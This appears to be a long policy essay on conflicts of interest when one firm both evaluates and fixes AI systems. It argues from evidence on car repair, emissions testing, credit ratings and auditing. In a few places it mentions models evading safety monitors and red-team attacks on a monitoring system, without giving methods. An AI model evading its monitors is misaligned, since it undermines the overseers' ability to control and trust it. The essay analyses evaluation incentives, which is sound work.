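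A developer could borrow both ideas, for example by paying a flat fee to have a fault fixed by whatever method works. But it is hard to make remedies equally profitable when one is a licensed product and another is a setting the client can change for free. Dulleck and Kerschbamer acknowledge a similar difficulty with their theory, which implies that a garage should earn as much on a fuse as on an engine. They doubt that customers would accept such a markup on a fuse.

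*The Economics of Credence Goods*, a later survey by Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017), explains that liability prevents inadequate treatment but does not necessarily prevent unnecessary treatment. A guarantee that the filter works therefore doesn't protect the company from buying a filter it didn't need. For AI, liability may be weak even against inadequate treatment. The driver in the model finds out at once if the car still won't start, but a filter that misses one attack in a thousand looks perfect until somebody finds that attack.

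### When the customer wants the fault found

Researchers can measure these biases directly in field experiments because they know the true condition of the car or tooth in advance. In studies of credit ratings and audit fees, they have to infer the true condition of what was rated or audited from past records.

*Should you trust your auto repair garage?* (2012) describes how the economist Henry Schneider took a used Subaru to 40 garages. Before each visit he loosened the battery cable and drained some of the coolant. Using a memorised script, he told every garage that he had recently bought the car and that it sometimes failed to start, and he asked for a thorough inspection. Only 27 garages told him about the cable, although his complaint pointed directly to it. Only 11 mentioned the low coolant, which can make the engine overheat and ruin it.

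The garages sold plenty of other work. More than half of the repairs in Schneider's undercover visits were unnecessary, according to *Credence goods in the literature*, a review by Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020). Greed can explain these, but it doesn't explain the missed coolant well, since a garage could have charged for dealing with it. Carelessness or lack of skill seems more likely. Recommending many fixes therefore doesn't show that an evaluator looked hard for faults.

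Schneider also tested whether the hope of repeat business made garages more honest. The driver appeared to be a one-time customer on some visits and a likely regular on others, but the likely regulars did not get significantly better service. This suggests that wanting to be hired again may not keep an evaluator honest, though losing one customer hurts a garage far less than losing one large developer would hurt an AI evaluator.

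In a larger experiment, reported in *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2020), Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent one test patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in Switzerland. The Journalist's Resource describes him as a man in his twenties with a recent X-ray and one superficial cavity, for which Swiss guidelines recommend brushing and a check-up a year later. Fifty of the dentists, or 28%, recommended treatment anyway.

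The researchers varied how well-off the patient appeared to be and whether he signalled that he was seeking a second opinion. On standard visits, dentists recommended unnecessary treatment significantly less often when the patient appeared to have higher social status. The number of dentists nearby made no significant difference. Dentists with shorter waiting times were more likely to propose unnecessary work, which suggests that empty appointment slots add to the temptation. Dulleck and Kerschbamer had ended their paper by advising people to choose an expert with a long queue, and the dentists' behaviour supports this advice. It applies better to AI consultants, whose hours are limited, than to software sellers, who can license a filter to another hundred clients without hiring anyone.

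Balafoutas and Kerschbamer class all 50 recommendations as fraudulent, which seems too strong. Some of those dentists may have been cautious or may have disagreed with the guidelines. Neither experiment had a comparison group of experts who diagnosed but sold no treatment, so they can't show how much of the error came from combining the two jobs.

Evidence from medicine comes closer to that comparison. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer cite a study of American Medicare data from 1999 to 2005, in which doctors who were not radiologists ordered many more MRI scans after they acquired scanners and could bill for the scans themselves instead of referring patients elsewhere. Doctors who expected to need more scans may have been more likely to buy a scanner, but the timing fits the financial explanation. Kerschbamer and Sutter describe a similar pattern in Japan, where doctors may sell medicines from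 their own offices. Those doctors tended to prescribe the drugs with higher markups, even after controlling for the patient's condition and the drugs' effectiveness.

How much the customer appears to know also matters. In Athens, researchers took 348 taxi rides posing as locals, Greeks from out of town or foreigners. Drivers took both kinds of outsider on longer detours than they took locals. They overcharged foreigners, who were less likely to know the fare rules, on 23% of rides, compared with 6% for Greek passengers. Kerschbamer and Sutter stress that 77% of foreigners still paid the correct fare to a driver they would probably never meet again.

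A leading AI developer with its own security team is more like the local passenger, because it can reproduce an attack, question the severity rating and find out what other remedies cost. A hospital that hires the same evaluator to test a scheduling agent is more like the foreigner, so it should worry more about over-reporting.

### When the customer wants to pass

A driver with a faulty battery cable wants the mechanic to find it. But a driver taking an emissions test usually wants a certificate, and other people breathe the exhaust. A developer that needs a good report to launch a product is in a similar position, particularly if the likely victims of a fault are outsiders.

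California lets private garages test emissions, and some of them also do repairs. Those garages have a reason to fail too many cars, because a failure may bring them a repair job. However, Hubbard (1998), in *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, found from records of individual transactions that customers could generally give inspectors a reason to help them pass. In a later draft, *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, Hubbard (2001) reported that drivers were 30% more likely to return to a station where they had passed than to one where they had failed.

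An earlier version of the research, *Consumer Beliefs and Buyer and Seller Behavior in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, found that if an independent garage failed one more car each month over the long run, it lost an average of 5.6 inspections a month. Service stations and new-car dealers lost fewer.

This is a rare real-world estimate of dF. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a garage earns $20 on each inspection and that half of the drivers who fail have the repair done there. One extra failure costs the garage $112 in lost inspections, so failing the car is profitable only if the average repair earns the garage more than $224. A National Academies committee drew the same contrast from Hubbard's work, noting that failing cars brings in repairs in the short term, while passing them brings in inspections over the long term.

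Regulators worried most about garages that checked their own repairs. In a 1996 report, GAO, the auditing arm of the US Congress, recorded the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) view that stations that both tested and repaired cars had an inherent conflict of interest. The EPA thought an inspector might pass a car that should fail because its owner was a regular customer, or because the same garage had repaired its emission controls. The agency gave programmes built on these stations about half the credit for cutting pollution that it gave to test-only programmes, a policy that became known as the "50-percent discount". The evidence for such a precise penalty was thin. GAO identified eight other studies since 1992, and only three directly compared types of programme.

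California has since collected a great deal of data on whether certified cars stay clean by stopping cars at random and inviting the drivers to take a voluntary roadside test. The Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Smog Check Performance Report* (2026) compares these results with the cars' inspection records from the previous year. In 2024 and 2025, the roadside failure rate was 14% for cars that had passed their official test at the first attempt and 65% for cars that had first failed and later received a certificate.

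The second figure comes from only 125 cars, and the rate two years earlier was 30% of 345 cars. The Bureau attributes the swing to the small samples. In both periods, though, cars that had needed a second attempt failed at more than twice the rate of the others. The pattern is also old. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Widespread fraud’ in California’s smog test program* reported a figure of 59% from an earlier roadside study, and a 2009 evaluation for the state concluded that many of these cars had received only temporary repairs or none.

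A passed retest was therefore weak evidence of a lasting repair. But the roadside figures cannot show how much of the problem came from garages that both repaired and retested cars, because they do not separate those cars from ones repaired and retested by different businesses, and because some owners tampered with their own cars.

Certificate counts are also inconclusive. Both test-and-repair and test-only stations can join STAR, a state scheme for stations that meet performance standards. The Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Smog Check Executive Summary Report* (2025) gives separate totals for cars that the state requires to use a STAR station, mostly older models and others likely to fail. For every 100 initial tests of these cars, test-and-repair stations issued 88.0 certificates and test-only stations issued 88.4. If test-and-repair stations were much more lenient, one might expect them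 to issue noticeably more. However, these are not pass rates, since a certificate can follow a retest, and the two types of station may attract different cars.

California has moved away from relying on the type of station. It once sent the cars most likely to fail inspection to test-only stations. It now sends them to STAR stations, which may also do repairs, and scores stations partly on how the cars they certified perform at their next inspection. Cars from high-scoring stations failed roadside inspections less often than cars from low-scoring ones. The California Health and Safety Code still bars a test-only station from referring drivers to a repair business in which it has a financial interest.

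Inspectors can have an incentive to be lenient even without repair income. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) studies vehicle inspections in Chile and finds that competing inspectors have an incentive to misreport, especially when drivers ignore the harm pollution does to others. The paper argues for giving each local market to a single inspector. Competition seems to have the opposite effect on repairs. Rasch and Waibel, using undercover tests by the German automobile association, found that garages facing more competition had less incentive to overcharge, while those in financial trouble had more.

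These results are consistent with firms competing to give customers what they want. Garages have a reason to be honest when their customers want an honest repair, while inspectors have a reason to be lenient when theirs want a pass. A developer choosing an evaluator may want honesty or leniency, depending on whether it is debugging a model or preparing to launch one.

### The case for combining the two jobs

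Separating diagnosis from repair works badly when having one firm do both is much cheaper, and so does asking for several opinions. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (Emons, 1997) gives the example of a car's transmission. Once a mechanic has opened it to find the fault, repairing it on the spot is cheaper than reassembling it and paying another garage to start again.

A firm that both evaluates AI systems and fixes them saves effort in a similar way. A team that has broken a monitoring system knows how the system is built, which attacks almost worked and why others succeeded. Apollo can use such knowledge when it helps OpenAI mitigate the weaknesses Apollo found in Codex auto-review. A second firm would need access to the same internal systems, a new security review and perhaps weeks of preparation. A good report with logs and working examples of each attack can pass on some of the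 knowledge, but a tester's sense of what to try next is harder to write down.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer also point out that second opinions deter dishonesty, because a seller who exaggerates may lose the customer, but that the customer pays for diagnosis twice. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the price of the remedy. Suppose the email filter costs the company $900,000, a refund cap costs $100,000, and there is a one-in-four chance that the cap would be enough. Checking the recommendation could save an average of $200,000. A $60,000 review of the logs and the severity rating is therefore worth buying if it can reliably show whether the cap would be enough, but repeating the whole evaluation for $300,000 is not.

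Another argument for letting one firm do both jobs is that experts are scarce. AI companies and safety officials have pointed out that the research community is small, and a strict division could leave too few people able to do either job well. This argument is stronger the more the two jobs overlap. Finding a new way for a model to evade its monitor and designing a better monitor may need the same few specialists, but installing and maintaining an email filter does not. Scarcity also means specialists have less need to recommend unnecessary work when they have a long waiting list, as the Swiss dentists' waiting times suggest.

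Theory sometimes favours separating diagnosis from treatment. *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* (Bester and Dahm, 2014) models a customer who must wait to learn whether the cheap treatment worked, and whose payments can depend only on the customer's report of the result. If one expert does both jobs, the best possible outcome becomes harder to reach as delay becomes more costly, but a contract can always achieve it if separate experts diagnose and treat.

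Hiring one firm to both evaluate a system and fix it makes most sense while the developer is debugging the system in private. The developer can reproduce the faults and bears much of the cost of a bad purchase. If its own engineers can also compare remedies, an exaggerated severity rating will probably cost it some money and little else. A fast repair by people who already understand the fault may be worth that risk.

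The case for using separate firms to test and to fix is stronger when customers, regulators or the public rely on the result, because they can't reproduce the tests and they suffer if the firm leaves out a fault that would have delayed a launch. It is also stronger when the severity of a fault is largely a matter of judgment and the profit on the fix is large compared with the testing fee. In those cases the developer gets most of the saving from using one firm, while much of the risk falls on other people.

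Most of the savings from using one firm to find and fix a fault come before the retest, because by then the firm has already used its knowledge of the fault to install the remedy. Hiring a second firm for the retest still costs money, since its testers need access to the repaired system, the original findings and enough time to invent new attacks. But the second firm didn't sell the remedy, so it has no reason to defend it.

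## Learning from credit ratings

Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies graded bonds that their own staff had helped to shape, much as a firm does when it retests its own filter. A credit rating is a letter grade for how likely a bond is to repay its investors, from AAA for the safest down to C, with D for bonds that have already defaulted. Grades from AAA to BBB− count as investment grade and anything lower as junk. Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, issue nearly all ratings.

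A US Senate panel reported in *Senate Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coburn Report On the Financial Crisis* (2011) that more than 90% of the AAA ratings credit rating agencies gave to mortgage bonds in 2006 and 2007 later fell to junk. The episode is unusually well documented because investigators obtained the agencies' emails and researchers could compare each rating with how the bond performed.

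### How an arranger got a top rating

An arranger, usually an investment bank, pooled thousands of home loans and sold investors bonds repaid from the borrowers' payments. It cut the pool into slices, with losses falling on the lowest slice first and reaching the top slice only after wiping out everything beneath it. Many banks, insurers and pension funds faced legal limits on holding low-rated bonds, so the arranger wanted the slice rated AAA, the highest rating, to be as large as possible.

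The panel's full report, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, describes the usual steps:

1. The arranger sent the agency data on every loan, with a plan for the slices and for the cushion that would protect the top one.
2. An agency analyst ran the data through the agency's model, which estimated how many borrowers would default, how much the defaults would cost, and therefore how large a cushion the AAA slice needed.
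3. The analyst compared this with the arranger's plan, and the two sides discussed changes, such as the size of each slice.
4. A committee of analysts and managers voted on the ratings.
5. The agency published the ratings if the arranger accepted them. An unhappy arranger could appeal.

Griffin and Tang (2009) explain in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* that an arranger could also pay a small fee to break its contract with a rating agency and try another. The first agency would then lose most of its fee, which could reach $135,000 for a mortgage bond and $750,000 for the more complex deals described below.

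A hypothetical pool of 100 loans of $1 million each shows why the assumptions in step 2 were worth arguing about. The agency rates a slice of the pool AAA only if it would take no losses in a severe recession.

| | Cautious assumption | Generous assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who default in a severe recession | 40 | 30 |
| Loss on each default | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Cushion needed below the AAA slice | $20 million | $15 million |
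| Size of the AAA slice | $80 million | $85 million |

If AAA investors accept 5% interest and investors in the lower slices want 9%, moving $5 million into the top slice saves $200,000 a year in interest without changing the loans. But if a recession comes and 40 borrowers default, the losses use up the $15 million cushion and AAA investors lose $5 million.

A collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, applied the same process to slices of other bonds instead of home loans. An arranger could pool BBB slices from many mortgage deals and get an AAA rating for most of the new pool. The rating depended heavily on how likely the bonds were to fail together. Suppose two bonds each have a 10% chance of failing, and a slice loses money only if both do. The slice has a 1% chance of loss if the failures are independent, but a 10% chance if the same housing slump would cause both. Richard Gugliada, who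 had run S&P's CDO group, told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that S&P had set its measure of joint default for mortgage bonds at 40 out of 100, and that the crisis showed it should have been 80 or 90.

### Where rating turned into advice

Arrangers had free access to the agencies' software, so they often knew what a deal would score before they applied. This access was not itself advice, because every arranger saw the same model. Advice began in step 3, when an analyst who would recommend the rating discussed how to change a particular deal to get the grade the arranger wanted.

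Vertical ABS CDO 2007-1, a deal arranged by the bank UBS, shows how far this could go. In April 2007, days before the deal was due to close, its BBB slice failed S&P's cash-flow test by a hundredth of a percentage point. An analyst reported that a colleague had "tried a lot of ways to have the model passed". A day later the team found an error in its own calculations that had made the test too strict, and the slice passed. The error may have been real, but the analysts had been looking for reasons to pass the deal and probably wouldn't have noticed an error in the other direction. Moody's, which had issued similar ratings, cut all but one of the slices to junk that October.

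Charlie McCreevy, then the EU commissioner for financial markets, doubted that an agency could rate a product objectively after advising a bank on how to structure it, according to *SEC Report Finds Deficiencies in Credit Ratings of Mortgage-Backed Securities* (Hamilton, 2008).

The agencies also sold advice as a separate product. A company planning a merger or a share buyback could pay to learn how the deal would affect its rating. S&P introduced this service in 1997, Moody's in 2000 and Fitch in 2002. The year before Fitch's launch, its chief executive, Robin Monro-Davies, said the firm had considered offering the service and had seen the potential conflicts, because an agency that has promised a company a AAA rating finds it harder to change its mind.

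Arrangers could shop among agencies, and the agencies also sold advice. These problems were separate from the issuer-pays model, although writers on the crisis often blame that model for all of this.

### Payment by issuers

Rating agencies once charged investors for their ratings. They switched to charging issuers in the early 1970s, around the time cheap photocopying made it easy for investors to share a rating without paying for it.

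Even an agency with no rivals would have had a reason to be lenient under the new model. Agencies earned a fee for each deal, and stricter ratings would have made fewer deals worth doing.

Griffin and Tang provide the best measurement of how far ratings departed from an agency's own analysis. They used data from one of the three big agencies on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, and compared the share of each deal that the agency's model would have rated AAA with the share that received that rating. The actual share was larger in 84% of cases. On average, the agency's adjustments to its model's results added about 12 percentage points to the AAA share.

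Suspiciously, the agency made its largest adjustments to the deals that did worst in its model. For the worst fifth, the model supported an AAA slice of 42.6%, and the agency added another 26.8 percentage points. It added almost nothing for the best fifth, so the adjustments made weak deals look more like strong ones. Neither the manager's experience nor extra protections such as insurance explained the adjustments, and deals with larger ones suffered more downgrades later. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed its model and its published default standards, the AAA slices would have been rated BBB on average, and investors would have valued them at $86 billion less.

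These figures come from a 2009 draft, but the published version, Griffin and Tang (2012), reports the same pattern of upward adjustments followed by worse downgrades.

The study cannot show why the agency made the adjustments. In every deal it covers, the issuer paid for the rating and could choose among agencies, and analysts discussed the deal's design, so there is no comparison group without these pressures. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2018) cites two studies in which ratings paid for by investors were more precise than those paid for by issuers. It also cites a study of American bonds that found no link between the size of the fee and the rating, although the sample may have been too small to detect one.

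The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, examined the three agencies for ten months and announced in July 2008 that it had found shortcomings in the rating process at each one. According to Insure Reinsure, a legal blog, no agency had specific written procedures for rating mortgage bonds and CDOs, some failed to document when they had departed from their models, and at least one regularly lowered its loss estimates for certain subprime loans without telling anyone. Unless an agency records why it departed from its model, it can't later show that it had a good reason.

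The most quoted evidence from the examination is weaker. In an April 2007 message, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *SEC faults credit-rating companies*, an analyst wrote that her firm's model missed half of a deal's risk, but that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it." S&P's president told Congress that the SEC had found no evidence that his firm lowered its standards to please issuers. Griffin and Tang thought this seemed correct on the SEC's evidence, since the SEC had read more than two million emails and found only a few embarrassing ones.

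The Senate's later investigation found more serious evidence, because it showed how strict staff were treated. Richard Michalek, a Moody's analyst, testified that Credit Suisse First Boston and Merrill Lynch had asked his managers to replace him on future deals, and that a Goldman Sachs team leader had praised his thoroughness while asking for somebody else. His supervisor confirmed this. Eric Kolchinsky, who had managed subprime CDO ratings at Moody's, said managers understood that they could lose their jobs if they lost market share. An AI developer that could influence which staff an evaluator assigns would have similar power over individual testers.

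### Shopping among agencies

Rating agencies could lose market share only because arrangers could take their deals to another agency. In a 2006 email, a UBS banker warned S&P that a stricter model might force the bank to use only Moody's and Fitch for its CDOs. In 2004, S&P staff wrote that they had lost a large deal for the Japanese bank Mizuho because they had asked for a much bigger cushion than Moody's, and that they needed to address the problem before future deals. In 2005, an S&P research director wrote that the company could have released a newer model months earlier if it had not needed to adjust its subprime figures to protect market share.

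Concessions were also hard to reverse. Moody's agreed to several shortcuts for one Credit Suisse deal on the understanding that they applied only to that deal. The bank then asked for the same treatment on the next one.

Emails can prove that this pressure existed, but they give little evidence of how often it changed a rating. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) tested how competition affected the ratings of ordinary corporate bonds. Fitch grew from a minor agency in the mid-1990s into a serious rival to Moody's and S&P, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. In the median industry, its share of bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Becker and Milbourn compared the quality of Moody's and S&P ratings across industries as Fitch's share changed.

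Where Fitch gained market share, the other two agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting default. In one calculation, where Fitch's share was small, companies that S&P rated as junk were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade, compared with only 2.2 times where Fitch's share was large. Accounting figures predicted defaults equally well in both settings, so the companies had not simply become harder to judge.

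Becker and Milbourn think this result arose because competition reduced the future profits an agency could expect from a good reputation, which made accuracy less valuable to it. Shopping in the strict sense does not explain the result, because Moody's and S&P rate essentially all public corporate bonds in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays. An issuer therefore cannot escape a low rating by refusing to hire them.

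The finding is disputed. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) found no significant link between Fitch's growth and higher ratings when they used stronger controls for differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn themselves mention a study of insurers in which a second agency's arrival improved the quality of ratings.

Shopping was easier for CDOs, where issuers could withhold data from agencies they had not hired. But *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, by Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, found that slices rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated AAA by only one agency. If arrangers had merely picked the most lenient agency, the slices with only one AAA rating would be expected to perform worse. The agencies also adjusted their results upward when their rival's assumptions were more lenient. The paper calls this catering,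 meaning that the stricter agency lowered its standards to match its rival's and avoid losing the client.

Hiring two AI evaluators may therefore offer less protection than it seems. If each knows the other's likely verdict and wants next year's contract, the stricter one has a reason to soften its report. To avoid this, they would need to reach their conclusions separately.

But a lack of competition can also make ratings worse. Frank Raiter, who had run S&P's mortgage-bond ratings, told the Senate that his managers would not pay for a better model because S&P already rated about 92% of the market, so better ratings would not bring in more revenue.

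### Selling other services

Baghai and Becker's study of India comes closest to testing the combined-services conflict separately from the issuer-pays conflict. In 2010, India's securities regulator ordered rating agencies to disclose every year which rated companies also bought other services from them, such as risk-management advice and consulting. Many companies had ratings from more than one agency, so Baghai and Becker could compare ratings of the same company in the same year from an agency that sold it consulting and one that did not. Issuers paid for both ratings, so the issuer-pays conflict cannot explain the difference between them.

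The agency that sold consulting to a company rated that company 0.3 notches higher on average. A notch is one step on the rating scale, such as from BBB to BBB+, so this was about the same as raising three in ten companies by one notch. The effect grew with the amount the company paid and was largest near grades that matter for regulation and contracts, such as the bottom of investment grade.

A comparison of buyers with non-buyers, adjusted only for industry, shows a gap of about three notches, ten times the gap found within companies. Most of the larger gap arises because strong companies buy more consulting. About 31% of AAA companies bought other services, compared with less than 1% of those below investment grade.

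Among companies with the same rating, those that bought other services from their rating agency defaulted more often in the following year, and the difference grew with the amount they paid. This suggests that their higher ratings were not explained by something reassuring the agency had learned while consulting. The median buyer spent only 520,000 rupees a year, roughly $10,000 at the time.

The study cannot fully establish whether the sales or the generous ratings came first. A company might have rewarded whichever agency already rated it most generously. That would still be a conflict of interest, but the prospect of sales, rather than the sales themselves, would have influenced the rating.

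The bias also existed despite two common safeguards, separation and disclosure. The Indian agencies provided their other services through separate subsidiaries and had formal barriers between those businesses and the rating staff. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, noted in 2018 that the agencies still cited these barriers as proof that they had no conflict. The companies' purchases of these services were also public. Baghai and Becker suspect that disclosure had reduced the bias before they measured it, but it had not removed it.

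### Bad incentives and bad models

Conflicts of interest were only one cause of the ratings disaster. The agencies' models relied on mortgage records from years when house prices were rising, and those records included few of the riskier loans that lenders began making after 2003. A former Moody's manager compared this to using a century of Antarctic weather to forecast the weather in Hawaii. An honest agency paid by investors could have made the same mistake, and many investors did make it.

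Poor models and conflicts of interest are hard to separate completely as explanations, because the agencies chose how much to spend on their models. Moody's generally bought no new loan data for its mortgage-bond model between 2002 and 2006, when its revenue was soaring. Weak models also left more to analysts' judgment, which gave clients more room to pressure them. A reasonable reading is that poor models explain much of the overall failure, while conflicts explain why the errors so consistently favoured the arrangers.

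The courts never settled whether conflicts of interest had influenced the agencies' ratings. The US Department of Justice sued S&P in 2013, claiming that its business relationships with investment banks had done so, and S&P settled for $1.375 billion in February 2015. Moody's settled with federal and state authorities for nearly $864 million in January 2017. These settlements came eight to ten years after the agencies had collected the fees, and many of the managers responsible had left. Investors who sued the agencies mostly lost, because courts accepted that ratings were opinions protected as free speech. An AI safety evaluator that describes its reports as opinions might try the same defence.

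### The remedies

Under paragraph (c)(5) of Rule 17g-5, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2009, a credit rating agency may not rate a product if the agency or an affiliate has advised on that product's design. Analysts may still tell the arranger how a proposed deal would be rated, so that the arranger can change it. The SEC allows this because a ban on feedback would make the process less transparent. Baghai and Becker doubt that anyone can reliably tell permitted feedback from forbidden advice, and think it unclear how much difference the rule has made.

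The American rule also covers less than the conflict in the Indian study. It stops an agency from rating its own designs but lets it sell unrelated consulting to a company it rates. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* contrasts this with the much tighter limits on what American auditors may sell to the companies they audit.

The EU went further with its 2009 regulation, which forbids an agency to advise a company it rates on that company's corporate or legal structure, assets, liabilities or activities. Analysts also may not suggest, even informally, how to design a structured product that their agency expects to rate. Agencies can still sell some other services, such as market forecasts and pricing analysis, if they disclose them and ensure that this work creates no conflict of interest with their ratings.

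Rule 17g-5 also addresses ratings shopping. Arrangers of structured products must give rival agencies access to the data they provide to the agency they hired, so that the rivals can publish their own ratings. The aim is to make structured products more like corporate bonds, whose issuers cannot avoid a strict agency by declining to hire it.

A bolder proposal would have stopped arrangers from choosing the rating agency. In May 2010 the US Senate voted for an amendment by Senator Al Franken under which a board would assign an agency to provide the first rating of each structured product. Issuers would still have paid, but they could no longer have rewarded a lenient agency with the next deal. The final Dodd-Frank Act instead ordered the SEC to study the plan. The SEC published its study in December 2012 and held a public discussion the following year, but never adopted the system, so its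 effect on ratings remains unknown. The system would not have stopped agencies from selling consulting to the companies they rated.

The effects of the rules that did pass are hard to isolate because supervision tightened and the market for structured products collapsed around the same time. The most encouraging evidence comes from ratings of governments. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examined ratings from four agencies between 2000 and 2016 and found that greater regulatory pressure weakened their tendency to inflate ratings to win market share. This suggests that supervision can help, but it doesn't show which rule was responsible.

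The newest rules cover ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters. Firms that sell these ratings often also sell advice on how to improve them, so ESG rating resembles AI evaluation more closely than bond rating does. An EU regulation adopted in 2024, with most requirements due to apply from 2 July 2026, requires providers to obtain authorisation or another form of approval from the EU's markets regulator. It forbids them to offer consulting, credit ratings or audits from the same legal entity. For some other activities, such as investment services, internal safeguards can be enough.

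Under the EU regulation, a sister company may still do the consulting. This resembles the Indian arrangement, in which separate subsidiaries did not prevent biased ratings. However, the EU also supervises providers and requires them to manage conflicts within their wider group. The regulation is too new for anyone to know how well it works.

### How far the comparison extends to AI

AI evaluators resemble credit rating agencies in several ways. They depend on a few large clients, as the agencies depended on a few investment banks. Their conclusions involve judgment, and a small change in an assumption can decide whether a model passes. They also talk to developers about what would make a system pass, and similar conversations led the rating agencies to give advice. A developer can deny a strict evaluator access to an unreleased model, as the arranger of a CDO could withhold data from a strict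 agency.

Rating agencies had almost no reason to be too harsh, because a low grade did not create demand for a product they could sell. The evidence from credit ratings therefore applies to under-reporting and lenient retests, but is little help in judging whether first findings are exaggerated.

The remedies also differ, because a good filter or a retrained AI model can reduce the danger itself. When an arranger enlarged the cushion below the AAA slice, it protected some investors at the expense of others and left the loans as risky as before. Forbidding an evaluator to help with repairs could therefore harm the public more than forbidding a rating agency to help with a deal.

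Credit ratings differ most from AI safety evaluations in how people discover mistakes. Bond issuers either repay or default, so researchers can count the defaults at each grade and see whether an agency was too generous. The Senate subcommittee recommended that the SEC use such records to rank agencies by accuracy. Even for bonds, the evidence comes slowly, because many corporate bonds get their first rating ten or twenty years before they mature.

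An AI evaluator may never build up a comparable record, and its first visible failure could be a disaster. Suppose it approves 20 models, each with a 5% chance of causing a serious incident within a year. If the incidents are independent, the chance of a year with none is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. If the risk per model were only 1%, the chance would be about 82%. A year without incidents could easily happen in either case, so it does little to distinguish a careful evaluator from a careless one.

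The mortgage crisis shows that a clean record can mislead when one event could cause many failures at once. In September 2007, two months after the mass downgrades began, only 0.04% of the mortgage bonds S&P had initially rated AAA had ever defaulted, by its count.

AI evaluations have one advantage over credit ratings, which is that they can be tested without waiting for a real attacker. A second team can attack the AI system and its filter as long as the developer gives it access, whereas nobody in 2006 could trigger a housing slump to test a rating.

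## Deciding which services to prohibit: the company audit

Company auditors face much tighter limits than credit-rating agencies on what they may sell to the businesses they judge. An auditor examines a company's accounts and tells shareholders and lenders whether the accounts are reliable. American and European law both list services that an auditor may not sell to a company it audits. An AI developer can start from those lists when deciding which services its evaluator must give up, although the lists need some changes to fit AI.

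### Enron and Arthur Andersen

By 2000, the five largest accounting firms all sold tax advice and consulting as well as audits. Auditing a client helped them sell it these other services, because audit staff already knew its managers, systems and problems. One of the five, Arthur Andersen, audited Enron, a large American energy company. The Globalist's *Enron Engulfs America*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, including $27 million for consulting, which was more than it paid for the audit.

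Enron looked healthier than it was because it kept many of its assets and debts out of its published accounts. In a report on the company's collapse, the U.S. Senate (2002) found that directors had seen a chart showing $27 billion of Enron's $60 billion in assets held this way. The deals that did the most damage were four transactions called the Raptors, which worked roughly as follows:

1. Enron owned risky investments and would have to report a loss if they fell in value.
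2. For each transaction, it arranged the creation of a new entity that promised to cover such losses.
3. A partnership run by Enron's own staff put $30 million into the entity, so that Enron could treat it as a separate business. Enron assured the partnership that it would get its money back within six months, plus $10 million.
4. Enron backed the entity's promise mainly with its own shares and with contracts to buy them.

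Enron had in effect bought insurance from a company whose main asset was Enron shares. The insurance would fail if Enron's share price fell at the same time as the investments it covered, and both fell together. Within a year Enron had used the Raptors to offset almost $1 billion of losses.

Andersen accepted the $30 million as independent money and agreed that the Raptors could offset Enron's losses. When the Raptors ran short of assets, Andersen helped Enron devise arrangements to prop them up. Its auditors were then judging structures their own firm had helped repair, which is the self-review threat. In September 2001, Andersen changed its opinion of the accounting. The next month, Enron took a $710 million charge against earnings and reduced shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion. It filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

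The case is weaker evidence against consulting than its fame suggests. Fox News (2015) describes a meeting in February 2001 at which Andersen's staff discussed the conflicts of interest of Enron's chief financial officer, who was earning money from one of the partnerships. Andersen decided to keep the client, estimating that it could manage the risks and that fees could reach $100 million a year. That figure covered all fees, so nobody can tell how much the hope of more consulting influenced the decision. An audit-only firm would still have had $25 million in audit fees to lose if it displeased Enron.

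In 2002, a court convicted Andersen of criminal charges connected with Enron, and the firm gave up its American licences. The Supreme Court later overturned the verdict, but rivals had already bought most of the business, according to The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen*. The collapse left four very large accounting firms, which makes it harder for a company to use different firms for auditing and advice.

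### What American auditors may not sell

Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (*Public Law 107–204*). Section 201 bars an accounting firm from providing eight kinds of service to a public company it audits. The Act does not include reasons for the individual bans, but three principles explain nearly all of them: an auditor should not audit its own work, act as the client's management, or be the client's advocate.

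| Banned service | Why it conflicts with the audit | Main principle |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and other work on the accounting records | The auditor would check entries that its colleagues had made | Own work |
| Designing or installing financial information systems | The auditor would rely on figures from a system its firm had built | Own work |
| Appraisals, valuations and opinions on whether a deal's price is fair | The firm's estimate could end up in the accounts | Own work |
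| Actuarial services, such as estimating future pension costs | The same problem, with estimates that are especially hard to check | Own work |
| Running the company's internal audit | The outside auditor would assess checks that its own firm performed | Own work and management |
| Management functions or human resources | The firm would make decisions it must later judge, or help choose the people who make them | Management |
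| Acting as broker, dealer, investment adviser or investment banker | The firm would promote the company's shares or gain from its deals | Advocacy |
| Legal services, and expert services unrelated to the audit | The firm would argue the client's side | Advocacy |

A ninth item lets the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Act created to supervise auditors, prohibit other services by regulation. The PCAOB may also exempt particular firms or transactions from the bans.

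The bans apply to each client separately. An accounting firm may design financial systems for one company and audit another, so it can keep most of its consulting business. The bans also cover only services provided "contemporaneously with the audit".

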